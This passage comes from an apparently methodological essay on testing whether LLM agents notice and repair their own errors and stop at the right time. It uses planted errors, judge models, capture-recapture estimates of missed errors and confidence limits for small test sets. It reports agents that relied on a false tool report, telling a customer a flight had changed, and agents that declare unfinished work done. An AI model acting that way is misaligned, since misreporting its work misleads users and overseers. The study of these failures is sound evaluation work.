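If the developer can't build a realistic sandbox, the silent operator should keep the power to block a fixed list of actions, such as payments and deletions. A silent run in which the operator has to block an action counts as a failure. Otherwise the test would leave out the agent's worst errors and make the operator look unnecessary.

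### Planting errors

In ordinary runs, nobody knows how many errors the agent had a chance to correct, so the developer can plant errors and count how many the agent notices and repairs.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) did this with a table of information that people had extracted from research documents. The model that checked the table caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed two swapped columns and a set of swapped rows, so it reported 40 wrong cells as correct and cited page numbers to support them. A test of the report agent should include swaps like these, since every number in a swapped column is a real number from the ledger.

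The agent also has to review work with no planted error, because otherwise an agent that finds fault with everything would get a perfect score. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a script to produce 100 correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk, then made 300 faulty copies by changing one step in each. A small judge model based on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, but also all 100 correct ones.

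Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct originals a judge flags from the share of their faulty copies it flags. The small judge scored about zero. A larger model, shown only the customer's request and the agent's reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that didn't change the reply, but it scored exactly zero on them because it flagged the same share of the correct originals. When he showed it every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 such faults and none of the correct runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents by planting a wrong input that looks valid and measuring its effect against a clean run of the same task.

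A planted error is a fair test of noticing only if the agent could have discovered it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, planted one in simulated airline bookings by having a tool report that it had updated a reservation when it had not. In 101 of 141 runs the agents relied on this false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Their records show what each agent had seen by then:

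| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the false report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

In the 17 runs, the agent went ahead despite evidence it already had. In the other 84, it hadn't looked for the evidence or looked too late. These two failures need different fixes, and the second may be easier. Part of the interface encouraged agents to reread the reservation. When He and colleagues removed this cue in a matched test, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

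In 26 of the 27 cases where an agent saw the evidence late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. He and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the agent had repaired anything. A customer who has been told that the flight changed may already have left for the airport. The developer of the report agent should record when the contrary evidence appeared, when the agent first used the wrong figure, and whether the final report and every copy the agent had sent were right.

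To test whether the agent stops at the right time, the developer could give it 20 ordinary tasks, 20 finished reports that need no changes, and 20 tasks that it cannot complete because a ledger is missing. An agent that always declares success after one pass would do well on the finished reports and badly on the tasks with missing ledgers.

### Planted errors that are unlike natural ones

Developers usually plant errors that are easy to create, and an agent may catch these more easily than the errors it makes itself. Suppose a developer plants 30 swapped digits and 30 figures from the wrong table. The agent catches 27 of the swapped digits and 9 of the wrong-table figures, or 60% overall. If only one in ten of the agent's own errors is a swapped digit and the rest are figures from the wrong table, it would catch 36% of them at the same rates.

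The developer can correct for this by weighting the results to match the natural mix of errors, but only for types that somebody thought to plant. Mohammadi also had a language model run the support desk on 60 tasks. A set of rules found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. His step-checking judge had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops, but it flagged only 6 of these 13. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern his planting program never produced.

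Natural errors, which the agent makes on its own, are a better test than planted ones, but someone has to find and label them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude to annotate failed runs, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of 95. A sensible compromise is to collect natural errors from the agent's past runs and plant them in new runs.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

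An audit misses errors too. One way to estimate how many is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed and decide whether to inspect again. They have done so since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

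Suppose two auditors separately read the same batch of reports. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second auditor found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that auditor finds 60% of all errors, the 30 they found must be 60% of the total, so the total is 50. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two auditors found and *m* is the number they both found. Together they found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), which leaves about four undiscovered. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of up to about 55 errors, so there could be as many as nine left.

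The estimate assumes that the auditors work independently, meaning that one auditor finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. It also assumes that every finding is a real error and that the developer can tell when two findings describe the same one. Independence is the hardest of these to arrange, because some errors are easier to see and both auditors will tend to find those. This makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate too low.

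In the worst case, both auditors miss the same errors. If neither knows the rule about refunds, the reports might contain another 20 errors that neither would report. One auditor would still find 40 errors and the other 30, with 24 in common, so the formula would still give 50 when the true number is 70. Using the same language model for both audits makes this problem more likely. Eigner and colleagues recommend repeating a sample of any AI audit with a different model or a person.

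The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor concentrates on the figures and the other on the text, they will find few of the same errors. With 12 errors in common instead of 24, the formula would give 100.

*Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on natural defects, using two inspections of real requirements documents from a student project course. The estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

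The estimate also affects the agent's score. Suppose the auditors worked from complete trajectories and saw that the agent had corrected 23 of the 46 errors they found, or 50%. If the agent also missed the four undiscovered errors, its true rate was 23 of 50, or 46%. If there were 20 more errors that nobody could recognise, the rate would be 23 of 70, or 33%.

### What a perfect score on a small test means

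Ten successes in ten trials look convincing, but an agent that fails quite often can produce them by luck. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 26% at 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten. The same limit applies to Proof-or-Stop's result of no false completions in ten scenarios.

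| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

(Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which gives slightly higher limits. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, and he reports an upper limit of 3.6%.)

Small test sets are common. *AgentCheck* (2026) planted 12 types of fault in the responses that five agents got from their tools, and scored each agent out of ten on each type. Of the 60 scores, 25 were a perfect ten. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would get a perfect score about 35% of the time, so some of the 25 could easily be due to luck. The totals out of 120, which ranged from 77 to 105, are a safer basis for comparing the agents.

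A small false-alarm rate can also matter a lot when faults are rare. Mohammadi calculates the effect for his step-checking judge, assuming that 5% of runs are faulty. If the judge's true false-alarm rate is zero, every run it flags is faulty, but if the rate is 3.6%, only 55% of the flagged runs are faulty.

The trials also have to be independent. Running the report agent ten times on the same quarter tests whether its results are repeatable, but shows little about how it would do on other quarters. Mohammadi planted one fault, an invented promise at the end of the reply, 50 times using only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught one of the sentences 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42 tries. These were not 50 independent trials, because the result depended almost entirely on which of the four sentences the judge read.

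### Matching claims to evidence

Any agent that runs for long enough will sometimes fail, so a claim that an agent corrects itself needs a stated rate, a kind of task and a limit set before the test. The four claims below need separate tests because an agent might notice most of its errors but repair few of them, or stop at the right time only because an operator was watching.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Observation that would refute it |
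|---|---|---|
| "It notices its errors" | It flags far more faulty runs than matching clean ones, for natural errors as well as planted ones, without a prompt that depends on the answer | It flags clean work about as often as faulty work, or misses most of the natural errors that auditors find |
| "It repairs them" | A hidden check finds the final work and its side effects right after the agent's own changes, and clean work stays right | It describes the error but leaves the wrong figure in place, or it spoils as many reports as it repairs |
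| "It knows when to stop" | It finishes ordinary tasks, leaves completed work alone, and reports impossible tasks as impossible, with nobody ending the runs | It reports unfinished work as done, keeps editing a correct report, or continues until the budget runs out on a task that it can't complete |
| "It needs no operator" | In a removal test with equal computing budgets and an unchanged harness, the whole confidence interval for the operator's contribution lies below the limit | The whole interval lies above the limit, or silent runs cause serious harm that an active operator would have prevented |
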